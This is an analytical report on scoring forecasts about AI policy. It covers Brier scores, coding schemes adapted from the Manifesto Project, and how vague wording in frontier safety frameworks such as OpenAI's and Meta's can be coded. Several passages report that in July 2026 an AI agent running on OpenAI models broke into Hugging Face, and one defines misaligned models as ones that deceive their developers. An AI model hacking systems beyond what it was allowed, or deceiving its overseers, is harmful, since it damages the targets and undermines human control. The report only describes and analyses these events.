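# Turning AI Policy Texts into Measurable Outcomes for Scoring Forecasts

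## What has to happen before a forecast about AI policy can be scored

Forecasting AI policy means assigning probabilities to future acts of governments and AI companies, such as a legislature passing a certain law, enough states ratifying a treaty, or a company keeping a promise about safety. Scoring means going back after the deadline and comparing each probability with what happened. The calculation is simple, but establishing what happened takes a lot of work because the events consist of legal wording, company documents and conduct that outsiders see only in part.

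Suppose a forecaster writes in December 2026: "There is a 70% chance that OpenAI will delay a model release before the end of 2027 because its safety framework requires it." A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous AI capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. On 1 January 2028, a reader with every relevant document might still not know whether to mark the forecast right or wrong.

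The first problem is the framework. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, collected the main clauses of such documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under the second version of OpenAI's framework, the company does not deploy a model above its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". That sentence contains no number or test, so two readers can disagree about whether the framework required anything. OpenAI may also replace the second version before 2027 ends, and the forecast does not specify whether a later version counts. "Release" could mean use by staff, access for a few customers or a public launch. Establishing a delay requires an original date, which companies often do not disclose, and establishing "because" requires knowing their motives.

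A forecast question is a question about the future with a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. A workable example might be "By 31 December 2027, will OpenAI state publicly that it postponed the general release of a model because the model had not met a requirement of its safety framework, in whichever version was then in force?" Resolution is the official decision on the answer, normally yes or no. If the organisers cannot fairly give either answer, they can annul the question, which means cancelling it without a score.

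### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. If the OpenAI question resolves yes, the 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it resolves no, the same forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so an average above 0.25 is worse than answering 50% every time. A single score means little, because even a good forecaster's 70% forecasts should resolve no three times in ten, so people compare averages over many questions. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the measure in 1950 in a form that adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. His form gives scores twice as large on yes-or-no questions, so averages from two sources are directly comparable only if both use the same form.

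Under a squared-error score, where lower is better, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of yes is *p* but reports *q*. The expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster can't change *p*(1 − *p*), and the other term is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.25 by reporting 90%. This assumes that the recorded outcome is the true one. If the people who resolve questions record yes too readily, the best number to report is the chance that they will record yes, rather than the chance that the true answer is yes.

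### The policy texts and whom they bind

In this report, a policy text is a law, treaty, government-brokered pledge or company document setting out what an actor will or must do. In late 2026, the texts forecasters ask about most differ considerably in legal force.

Company safety frameworks began as voluntary documents and are not legally binding on their own. METR counted twelve companies with a framework in December 2025. Nine of the frameworks contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Cohere lowest at 8% and Anthropic highest at 34%. They concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to determine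 whether a company has kept them, which also makes it difficult to resolve forecasting questions from these documents.

The 2023 White House commitments are eight voluntary pledges by AI companies, including internal and external red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and public reports on significant new models. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies intend the pledges to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force. Nobody has the job of deciding whether the newer state and European laws qualify, so it is unclear whether the pledges still stand.

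The Seoul commitments are voluntary too. Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By METR's count, there were twenty signatories and twelve published frameworks at the end of 2025.

Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it binds every provider of general-purpose models within its scope. The European Commission accepts adherence to the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these providers since 2 August 2026. Meta had not signed the Code by then, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous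 AI Tests Regulators*).

California's SB 53 has been binding law since 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with its own framework. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law makes a company's own promises legally binding, although Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The rules may also change again, since CBS News (2026) reported that the attorney general and a state senator were introducing a bill to slow AI development and tighten the guardrails.

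New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to implement, publish and comply with frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

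The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024 but is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states (Council of Europe, 2024). Once it has them, it enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. The EU ratified in May 2026 and Bosnia and Herzegovina on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The November list, whose latest entry is dated 9 November, has no others. The convention therefore has two of the five ratifications it needs, but only one of the three from member states, because the EU is not a member state. Once in force, it will place duties on states, not on companies. Each state must apply it to its public authorities and must address the risks from private firms,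 but may choose how to address those risks.

### Text, conduct and effect

A forecast about any of these documents may concern the text itself (its wording or legal status), the conduct of the actors under it, or its effect on the world. The same document can give rise to very different questions:

| Policy text | Text | Conduct | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Will California shorten the 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents? | Will a given developer report its next incident within 15 days? | Will developers have fewer serious incidents than they would have had without the law? |
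| EU Code of Practice | Will Meta's name appear on the list of signatories? | Will the AI Office find that a signatory departed from the Code? | Will signatories' models do less harm because of the Code? |
| Council of Europe convention | Will it enter into force by the end of 2027? | Will a given party send in its first report within two years of joining? | Will people harmed by AI systems obtain remedies they would otherwise lack? |

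Questions about text are the easiest to settle because the evidence is public, but the answer still depends on where and when someone looks. One copy of the European Commission's page on the Code lists 28 full signatories and another lists 21. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, and a copy from before Bosnia's move lists a single ratification. A resolver who relied on that copy in November would have undercounted ratifications by one.

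Conduct is harder to verify because much of it happens inside companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own risk practices and public bodies check their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A resolver has no better sources and usually has no power to demand documents. The evidence often supports only a finding of "no known violation", which is weaker than a finding that the company complied.

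Measuring a policy's effect requires comparing the real world with one in which the text did not exist, and nobody can observe that second world. Real events can also make a policy look more or less effective than it was. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI development platform Hugging Face. SB 53 had been in force for half a year, but it did not cover the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A forecaster could have correctly predicted that SB 53 would take effect and that no one would prove a breach of it, and still not have known whether a rogue agent would attack a company that summer.

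The 70% forecast about OpenAI combines three kinds of claim. "Requires" is a claim about text, "delay" is a claim about conduct, and "because" is a claim about effect, namely that the release came later than it would have without the framework. The rewritten question drops the claim about effect and depends on whether there is a public statement, which is conduct outsiders can see.

### Reliability and validity

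Rewriting the question this way makes scoring more reliable but somewhat less valid. Scoring is reliable when different people who apply the same rules to the same material record the same answer. Suppose OpenAI moves a launch from March to May after extra safety tests and gives no explanation. Under the original wording, one person may record a delay that the framework required, since the tests belong to the framework, while another records an ordinary delay. Under the rewritten question, both must record no, because OpenAI made no statement. Researchers measure such agreement with coefficients that correct for chance.

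A record is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. Suppose OpenAI postpones a launch because it is short of computing power, but announces that the model had not yet met the framework's safeguards. Coders who follow the rules will all record yes, but the record will be wrong about whether the framework restrained the company, which is what the forecaster cared about. Adding more coders would not help, since they would all read the same announcement.

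Question writers often have to choose between an outcome that can be resolved reliably and one that captures the behavior they care about. For scoring, reliability matters more, because if the outcome depends on who resolved the question, the score measures luck. A reliable record of a narrow fact can still be useful, provided that nobody later presents a good average score on "Will the company announce…?" questions as skill at predicting whether companies behave safely.

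### From text to score

The first step is to save a dated copy of the policy text, because companies and official registers revise their pages. Someone then writes a codebook, which sets out the categories, decision rules and examples. The codebook defines the coding unit, meaning the piece of text or conduct that receives one code, such as a clause or a company-year. It also breaks broad commitments into indicators, which are narrow questions that coders answer for every case. Ideally, two or more coders independently assign the text or action to the categories by following the codebook. The resolver then applies the forecast question's rules to the codes and records 1, 0 or an annulment. Forecasts on questions resolved as 1 or 0 can then be scored with the Brier formula.

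The OpenAI question might have three indicators: whether the company published a statement that it had postponed a model, whether the postponement concerned general release, and whether the statement gave an unmet requirement of the framework as the reason. If all three are met, the outcome is 1 and the 70% forecast scores 0.09. But if the statement appears on page 90 of a technical report and the coders search only the company's news page, the outcome is recorded as 0 and the same forecast scores 0.49, even though the coders agree with each other and the resolver follows the rules.

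## Building a coding scheme for policy texts

The coders in the last example missed a statement on page 90 because nobody had told them which documents to search. A coding scheme sets out rules like this before anyone reads a text for scoring. Political scientists have the most practice writing such schemes. Since 1979 the Manifesto Project, originally the Manifesto Research Group, has turned parties' election programmes into counts of statements about taxes, welfare, defence and other subjects. *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens, 2002) explains the procedure for hired coders who lacked the founders' background knowledge. People who resolve forecast questions are in a similar position, since they often know nothing of the question writer's intentions beyond the written rules.

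In *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff, whose textbook *Content Analysis* is a standard guide to the systematic coding of texts, requires coders to work separately, use only identical written instructions, and have qualifications common enough to make them interchangeable. If two researchers agree because they spent a month discussing the categories, their agreement doesn't show whether a stranger with the codebook would agree too.

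### Concept, documents and dates

The first step is to write down what the codes should include and exclude. Without this definition, even a large, careful dataset can measure the wrong thing. Researchers have often used Manifesto Project data to place parties on immigration, although before 2014 the project's codebook merged immigration with other issues. *Why automated coding of party positions from manifestos may produce misleading conclusions* (Ruedin, 2017) compared several methods on 283 manifestos from seven European countries. Positions from the old project data matched expert judgments less well than a crude count of how much each party wrote about immigration. Anyone forecasting whether AI companies will halt training could repeat the mistake by using a category that also covers halting a release, which METR counts separately.

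The next step is to choose which documents to code. Volkens chose election programmes because parties publish them before every election, usually ratify them at a convention, and use them to state the position of the whole party. If a party has no programme, her coders look for the nearest equivalent, such as a newspaper summary of its pledges.

Stelling and colleagues faced a similar choice of documents when they scored company safety frameworks. In an earlier round in 2024, their organisation, SaferAI, had used every public document. This time they read only the frameworks, because a framework is a continuing commitment, while a model card (the technical summary a company publishes with a model) may describe something the company did once. Companies also differ greatly in how much else they publish. For Anthropic, they scored version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which they judged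 more comprehensive than its newer Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic released version 3 of the policy in February 2026, after the scoring had ended, so the published score is for an older version.

A cut-off date prevents arguments about which documents count. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used only company-published information that they had gathered by 31 December 2024. Stelling and colleagues instead re-scored companies that changed their frameworks during the study. Their results were more up to date, but a forecaster couldn't have known in advance which version would count. Forecast questions need two dates, the last day on which a document can appear and the last day on which coders may search for it. Companies often bury or take down old pages, so a coder who searches in March may not find what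 was online in December.

### Dividing the text into units

Coders can divide a document by physical length, grammar (words, sentences or articles), topic, proposition or theme, according to Benoit's lecture slides *Day 6* (2012), which follow Krippendorff's textbook here. The Manifesto Project divides by proposition into quasi-sentences, each a set of words that contains one political idea. "We will cut taxes and reduce our military forces" contains two quasi-sentences because a coder can split it into two complete sentences by repeating "we will".

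Volkens applies this quite strictly. In one of her examples, a party promises to ban chemical weapons, refuse cruise missiles and begin talks on removing nuclear bases. These promises all concern disarmament, but they count as three units because they are distinct policies. A single argument, however, may run for many lines and still be one unit. *The Manifesto Corpus* (Merz, Regel and Lewandowski, 2016) gives a later version of the rule, under which a quasi-sentence contains "exactly one statement or message" and never crosses the end of a sentence. Coders split a sentence if it contains unrelated statements or if its parts could take different codes.

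In one sentence of the White House text, companies commit to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children and working to manage AI's risks. A Manifesto coder applying this rule would probably split that sentence into five units. Wang and colleagues made four indicators from it but none for managing risks, perhaps because that commitment is so broad that it is hard to tell what would violate it.

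Trained coders often divide the same text differently. *Natural Sentences as Valid Units for Coded Political Texts* (Däubler, Benoit and colleagues, 2012) discusses a sentence in an Australian manifesto that paired production sustainability with "its matching twin, environmental sustainability". The coder recorded one unit, on environmental protection, but another coder could reasonably have split the sentence at "and" and recorded a second unit on productivity. When the Manifesto Project had coders divide one test text into units, their totals had a standard deviation of 19 units, on a Benoit chart that runs from 120 to 220.

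Such differences change results even when coders agree on what every passage is about. Suppose one coder divides a chapter of a safety framework into ten units and finds that four of them, or 40%, are about security. A second coder splits two of those four units in half, so she counts six security units out of twelve and reports 50%.

These differences may matter less over long documents. Benoit reports a test on 15 manifestos in which researchers merged quasi-sentences back into ordinary sentences and gave each sentence one of its original codes. The share of each category barely changed, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between the two versions. Because the test reused existing codes, it can't show whether people reading whole sentences would have chosen the same ones. Automated coding gave a similar result. In *Strategies for political-statement segmentation and labelling in unstructured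 text*, Nikolaev and Papay (2025) trained a model to find and label quasi-sentences in manifestos from 41 countries. On a scale where 100 is perfect, it scored 40.7 when it had to find the boundaries itself and 48.6 when the researchers supplied them. The left–right position calculated from its labels correlated with the human-coded position at 0.74 and 0.75 respectively, so the boundary errors barely affected it.

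This averaging doesn't help with most forecast questions about AI policy, because they depend on one or two clauses. For example, suppose a company promises that it "will test each model before release and publish the results", then tests a model but publishes nothing. A coder who splits the promise into two units records one kept and one broken, but a coder who treats it as one unit has to choose. A forecaster who gave 60% to "the company will keep this commitment" then scores 0.16 if the coder chooses "kept" and 0.36 if the coder chooses "broken".

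One remedy is to have one person divide the text and give every coder the same numbered list of units. That person's judgment still affects the result, so the divided text should be public. Another remedy is to divide the text by a mechanical rule. Däubler and colleagues ended a unit at every full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or semicolon and treated each bullet point as a sentence. Such a rule does not split units that contain several ideas. One British excerpt has 112 quasi-sentences by the official count but only 83 ordinary sentences.

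Coders can also answer a checklist about the whole document instead of coding it in pieces. In Ruedin's comparison, party positions on immigration from checklists agreed closely with those from sentence-by-sentence coding, and the checklists took trained coders only 10% to 20% as long. That is encouraging for coding safety frameworks, although one issue in party manifestos is a fairly narrow test.

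### Categories and decision rules

Categories should be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that each unit belongs in exactly one. The Manifesto Project's 2002 scheme has 56 categories in seven policy areas, plus the code 000 for units that fit none. Each category has a number, a name, a short definition and examples. Category 101 in the Manifesto Research Group's *Standard Coding Categories Used to Code Party Election Programmes* (2025) covers favourable mentions of countries with which a party's own country has a special relationship, such as former colonies for Britain and the rest of Scandinavia for Sweden. When a definition depends on the country like this, Volkens has coders write down their interpretation in a protocol before they start.

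Subjects overlap however carefully the list is worded, so decision rules have to make the categories exclusive. For example, "We want more social security for workers" fits both welfare expansion and labour groups. Under Volkens's rule, a specific policy takes priority over a social group, so the unit goes to welfare. The exception is farming, where everything goes under agriculture. Both rules are somewhat arbitrary, but they are useful because they lead all coders to make the same choice.

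Codes for a company's conduct are harder to make exhaustive because they have to separate "no" from "not applicable" and from "no public evidence either way". Wang and colleagues used only 1 and 0. Companies that made no audio or image models often got credit for the watermarking indicators, and companies that disclosed nothing got 0, whatever they were doing in private. A reader who sees only the codes cannot tell these cases from actual compliance or noncompliance. But extra categories may be rarely used. Manifesto coders working on new democracies created more than 80 subcategories, and the project merged 30 of them back because they were almost empty.

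The remaining rules deal with borderline passages. Volkens has coders read the whole paragraph first, since the next sentence may explain an ambiguous one. Coders use section headings to break ties, and they code what a statement says without guessing at its consequences. The last rule matters a great deal for AI companies' policies, because a coder who distrusts a company will be tempted to code what the company is likely to do instead of what it promises.

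### Piloting, revising and freezing

Volkens requires each new coder to complete a test, submit it and wait for the supervisor's reply before coding a real programme. She also prints sample texts with the correct divisions and codes. In one of them, a single sentence from New Zealand's National Party describes unemployment as wasted productive effort and supports full employment and the dignity of labour. The answer key splits it into three units, each in a different category. Coders learn how to divide sentences faster from this example than from the rule's definition.

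Pilots are most useful on texts that will not count towards the results. Wang and colleagues developed their detailed criteria while scoring the companies, as disagreements came up. This is a natural way to handle vague pledges, but it means the criteria partly reflect the cases they are used to score. Doing the same for a forecast would be worse, because by then the coders may know which answer helps which forecaster. A team can instead pilot its scheme on older frameworks or on companies outside the question, rewrite the rules that caused trouble, and test them with new coders.

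After that, researchers should freeze the codebook and give it a version number and a date. Merz and colleagues store the Manifesto Project's texts and codes in a version control system that keeps every past edition, so researchers can name the edition they used and anyone can repeat the analysis. Before the project went digital in 2009, coders marked up paper copies and reported only totals, so outsiders could not check why a sentence had received its code.

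Improving a coding scheme's categories breaks comparison with earlier results, but freezing them preserves old mistakes. Benoit calls this "The Big Problem" of designing a scheme. The immigration data has old mistakes because the project kept its categories for a long time. I think the problem is easier to solve for forecasting than for a historical dataset, since each question can keep the codebook it opened with while new questions use the improved one.

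### Yes/no indicators and graded scales

A codebook for AI companies can use many narrow yes/no questions or a graded scale for each topic. Wang and colleagues used yes/no questions, turning eight pledges into 30 indicators. They argued that narrow questions reduce subjectivity because a scorer has only one boundary to consider, but acknowledged that binary scores discard information.

Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies on 65 criteria, giving 780 company-criterion pairs. They derived the criteria from a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the scoring study. Each pair received 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The steps are finer near the ends because the researchers thought it important to separate absence from a bare mention. A score of 25% means "partially addressed" and 50% means "moderately addressed". Firm promises score higher than discretionary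 ones. For some criteria, a company can earn full marks by either of two routes, such as running robust evaluations itself or paying outsiders to do so. The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged them to be, averaged the scores within four dimensions, and counted the dimensions equally.

One researcher did the initial scoring for three dimensions, and a second did it for governance. Two others then reviewed every score, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. Reviewing a score is a weaker check than scoring the text independently, because the reviewer starts from an existing answer. But the team published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 pairs, so outsiders can challenge any score.

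| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
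| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |

The scores are low partly because the criteria come from much older industries. A company that matched the twelve's best score on every criterion would reach 54%. The study also measures whether a company describes a process, so a company could do well with thresholds that are far too high to catch anything.

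G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, came third, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. This can matter even if the scoring was fair, because an organisation that helps draft a document will tend to include what it believes good risk management requires, and the criteria come from the same beliefs. Readers can use the published reasoning to check whether G42 earned each score under the criteria, but not whether other experts would have picked criteria that suit G42 less well.

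Grading preserves differences that a single yes/no indicator would lose. On having an executive risk officer, Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a related role without much detail, and the median was zero. A yes/no indicator would have to group those three companies either with Anthropic or with companies that mention nothing. However, Stelling and colleagues admit that the boundary between neighbouring grades is not always sharp. Averaging the grades also assumes that moving from 25% to 50% counts as much as moving from 50% to 75%.

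The weights given to each dimension can change how companies rank. Meta's four dimension scores average 21.25% and Google DeepMind's average 20.5%. Both companies' scores for identification, analysis and treatment total 70 points, so Meta's lead comes entirely from governance. If treatment counted for 40% of the total and the other dimensions for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8% to 21.0%. Giving identification the 40% instead would put OpenAI above Anthropic, by 33.0% to 32.6%. Small changes in grades can also change the ranking. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total, and two such changes to Google DeepMind's grades would erase Meta's lead.

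Yes/no schemes also have weights, though these are easier to overlook. Wang and colleagues count each of their 30 indicators equally, but they split the pledge on public reporting into seven indicators and the pledge on third-party reporting of vulnerabilities into two. The public reporting pledge therefore has three and a half times as much influence on a company's score.

Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. No weighting of SaferAI's four dimensions could give Meta 5%, because its lowest dimension score is 15%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope. They count only explicit commitments in frameworks, and Meta's had more detail on modelling risks and on monitoring after release, whereas other scorecards also count things like safety research and model cards. A question such as "Will Meta rank above Google DeepMind on safety?" therefore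 has no answer until its writer names the scorecard and the edition.

Yes/no indicators are usually better for forecasting because the Brier score requires an outcome of 1 or 0. A question can convert a graded score to a 1 or 0 by setting a threshold, such as "above 40%", but then any doubtful grade near the threshold can decide the outcome.

### One entry written out

In the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, Meta describes using "threat modelling to develop threat scenarios" for every catastrophic outcome on its list. One of those outcomes is the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. The matching scenario describes an AI system that carries out the whole attack, for instance to extort a ransom. Suppose a forecast question asks whether Meta's framework will contain this commitment at the end of 2027. The codebook entry might look like this:

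| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Does the company commit itself to developing a threat scenario for every catastrophic outcome in its framework? |
| Coding unit | One company's framework, in the latest version it has published by 31 December 2027 |
| Definition | A threat scenario is an account of how people's use of a model, or the model's own behaviour, could bring about a named outcome. |
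| Code as yes | The company states that it develops or will develop such scenarios, and the statement covers every outcome on its list. |
| Code as no | The company promises scenarios for only some outcomes, or promises only to "assess" or "monitor" risks. Statements outside the framework do not count. |
| Code as not applicable | The company has no published framework, or names no catastrophic outcomes in it. |
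| Hard case 1 | The company writes "we use threat modelling to develop scenarios", without "will". Code as yes. If it writes only "we have developed scenarios", code as no. |
| Hard case 2 | The company adds a new outcome but prints no scenario for it. Code as yes if the promise still covers every outcome. |

The first hard case arises because Meta describes a practice in the present tense, so a strict reader could say that it promised nothing. The entry counts the practice as a commitment because companies publish frameworks to set out how they will operate from then on. Stelling and colleagues preferred frameworks to model cards for the same reason, since a report of finished work doesn't imply that a practice will continue. In the second case, the missing scenario may well mean that Meta has broken its promise, but that concerns Meta's conduct and needs a separate indicator. Meta also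 mentions mapping the "causal pathways" that could lead to each outcome. That phrase could take a different code under Merz and colleagues' test, so it would also need its own indicator.

The question writer still has to say how a "not applicable" code resolves the forecast question. If Meta withdraws its framework, the commitment no longer exists and the sensible resolution is no, although a researcher comparing companies might prefer to leave Meta out of the average.

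xAI would be a good pilot case because it is the only company besides Meta that Stelling and colleagues found to publish concrete scenarios or causal pathways. If coders disagree about xAI, the definition of a scenario probably needs work. Meta gets a yes under this entry, while its graded score for risk modelling was 41%, the highest of the twelve companies. Meta would still get a yes if it deleted every published scenario and kept the one qualifying sentence. A question writer who cares about the scenarios should add an indicator for them before the codebook is final.

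## Coding vague and discretionary wording

The entry for Meta's framework contained one unclear phrase, which a single written rule resolved. Many clauses contain several phrases that are unclear in different ways, so coders need more than one way to resolve them.

One such clause comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the document behind the 70% forecast about a delayed release. A table in the framework lists levels of dangerous capability, the harm that might follow from each, and the safeguards required. A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if it can run whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit software flaws that matter in practice. One entry in the safeguards column is "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning large-scale use inside OpenAI. A misaligned model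 works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them.

### Five kinds of unclear wording

A clause is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct readings. In OpenAI's table, the column on harm describes what a model could do "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The column on safeguards doesn't mention autonomy. One reader may conclude that High cybersecurity capability triggers the misalignment safeguards by itself, and another that it does so only with autonomy. Both readings are fairly clear, and a coder can write them down.

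Vague terms such as "severe" have clear cases on either side but no sharp boundary. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". OpenAI defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A coder could still wonder whether 1,500 deaths count as "thousands", but few real cases will fall that close to the line. The requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm is a larger problem. An April 2025 blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that this standard would suit any dangerous capability level, so it can't distinguish the High standard from a stricter one.

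Some clauses lack a date, number or scope that would make them testable. OpenAI promises to "periodically review the latest research" on capabilities that it is still studying, without giving an interval. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework" and gives no date. Adding a date would make either promise testable, but no single number would do the same for "sufficiently minimize". Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise with no deadline, so a forecast question about such a promise has to set one.

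Discretionary clauses leave the decision to the company. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues studied use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. The word "may" can also be ambiguous. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for California and EU law, risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". That could let OpenAI skip stages, or it could just describe assessments that happen at various times.

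A commitment can also depend on what competitors do. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies measure risk against each other, they could all lower their standards over time. The same wording may therefore require less of OpenAI in 2027 than in 2026, and coders must study other companies' conduct to know how much it requires. The public acknowledgement gives coders a date for the change, and until OpenAI acknowledges a change, they can hold it to the original level.

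These kinds overlap, so coders should answer yes or no for each one instead of choosing the best fit.

### A ladder for obligation

A coder can rank commitments on the five-level scale below, based on the verb attached to the promised action. The first four examples come from OpenAI's framework, and the last is the phrase Stelling and colleagues quote.

| Rung | Typical verbs | Example | What would break the promise |
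|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Firm | will, must, require | "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards" | Deploying without them |
| 3. Expected | expect to, intend to, should | "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework" | Arguably nothing, since expectations can turn out wrong |
| 2. Effort | aim, strive, seek | "will strive to recommend further actions" | Not trying, which outsiders can rarely prove |
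| 1. Permission | may, could | "may opt to get independent expert opinion" | Nothing |
| 0. Consideration | may consider, may explore | "may consider" | Nothing |

Coders should code the whole verb phrase, because the first verb isn't a reliable guide. The rung-2 example, for instance, starts with "will". Coders should also read the headings. OpenAI's entry on misalignment starts with "Require", which belongs on rung 4, but its column is headed "safeguard guidelines". A codebook needs a rule for this conflict. One defensible rule is to code the entry's own verb and note the heading, because OpenAI says elsewhere that High models "must have safeguards" before it deploys them.

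For forecasts about conduct, the important gap is between rungs 1 and 2. On the bottom two rungs, the answer to "Will the company break this commitment?" is always no, because a company that does nothing has still complied. Forecasters who include many such questions will get excellent Brier scores by answering 0% every time. The difference between "may" and "may consider" matters mainly to people who track how wording changes.

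The levels of the scale may not be evenly spaced, so reporting how many clauses fall at each level is safer than averaging the levels.

### Who judges whether the condition is met

Strong verbs often come with a condition that the company controls. For example, OpenAI "will work with third-parties" to test its models' capabilities, but only if it deems that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The verb belongs on rung 4, but in practice OpenAI decides whether the duty ever arises.

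Coders should therefore separately record the verb and the judge, meaning whoever decides whether the wording is satisfied. Four codes for the judge cover most cases: anyone with public evidence, a named outside body, the company, or nobody named. OpenAI is the judge for its own capability thresholds. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, uses both test results and "holistic judgment", and senior management can reject the group's recommendations.

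A dispute over OpenAI's risk levels shows why the code matters. After two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outside experts argued that the company's models had reached "Critical", the level above High, at which OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, saying that "a plain reading" would put the models there. Johnston also said this was open to dispute, because the definition requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and it is unclear whether the flaws in this attack qualified.

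However, the definition has a second half, joined to the first by "OR". A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Severity levels don't matter for this half, but it is unclear whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and how much direction the models had. Coders should answer for each half separately, since a doubt about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

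OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the definition. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a different model, Astra, was the first it was designating Critical. So the question "Will an OpenAI model reach Critical by 31 July 2026?" probably resolves yes if outside experts judge and no if OpenAI does. "Will OpenAI designate a model Critical by 30 September 2026?" resolves yes whoever reads the announcement, but it measures only OpenAI's declarations.

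### "Cannot be determined" and the two bounds

Some outcomes can't be coded yes or no, however careful the coder is. These cases need two separate codes because they have different remedies. The "unclear text" code is for cases where the coder knows what happened but not what the company promised, which better question wording can fix. The "hidden facts" code is for cases where the promise is clear but the evidence is inside the company, which only disclosure can fix. Coders who use either code should record the missing word or fact, so that the codes don't become a way to avoid tedious cases.

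If organisers annul every question given this code, the remaining questions will come mostly from companies that write clearly and publish a lot. A forecaster's average score will then be a poor measure of their skill at forecasting companies that write vaguely or publish little.

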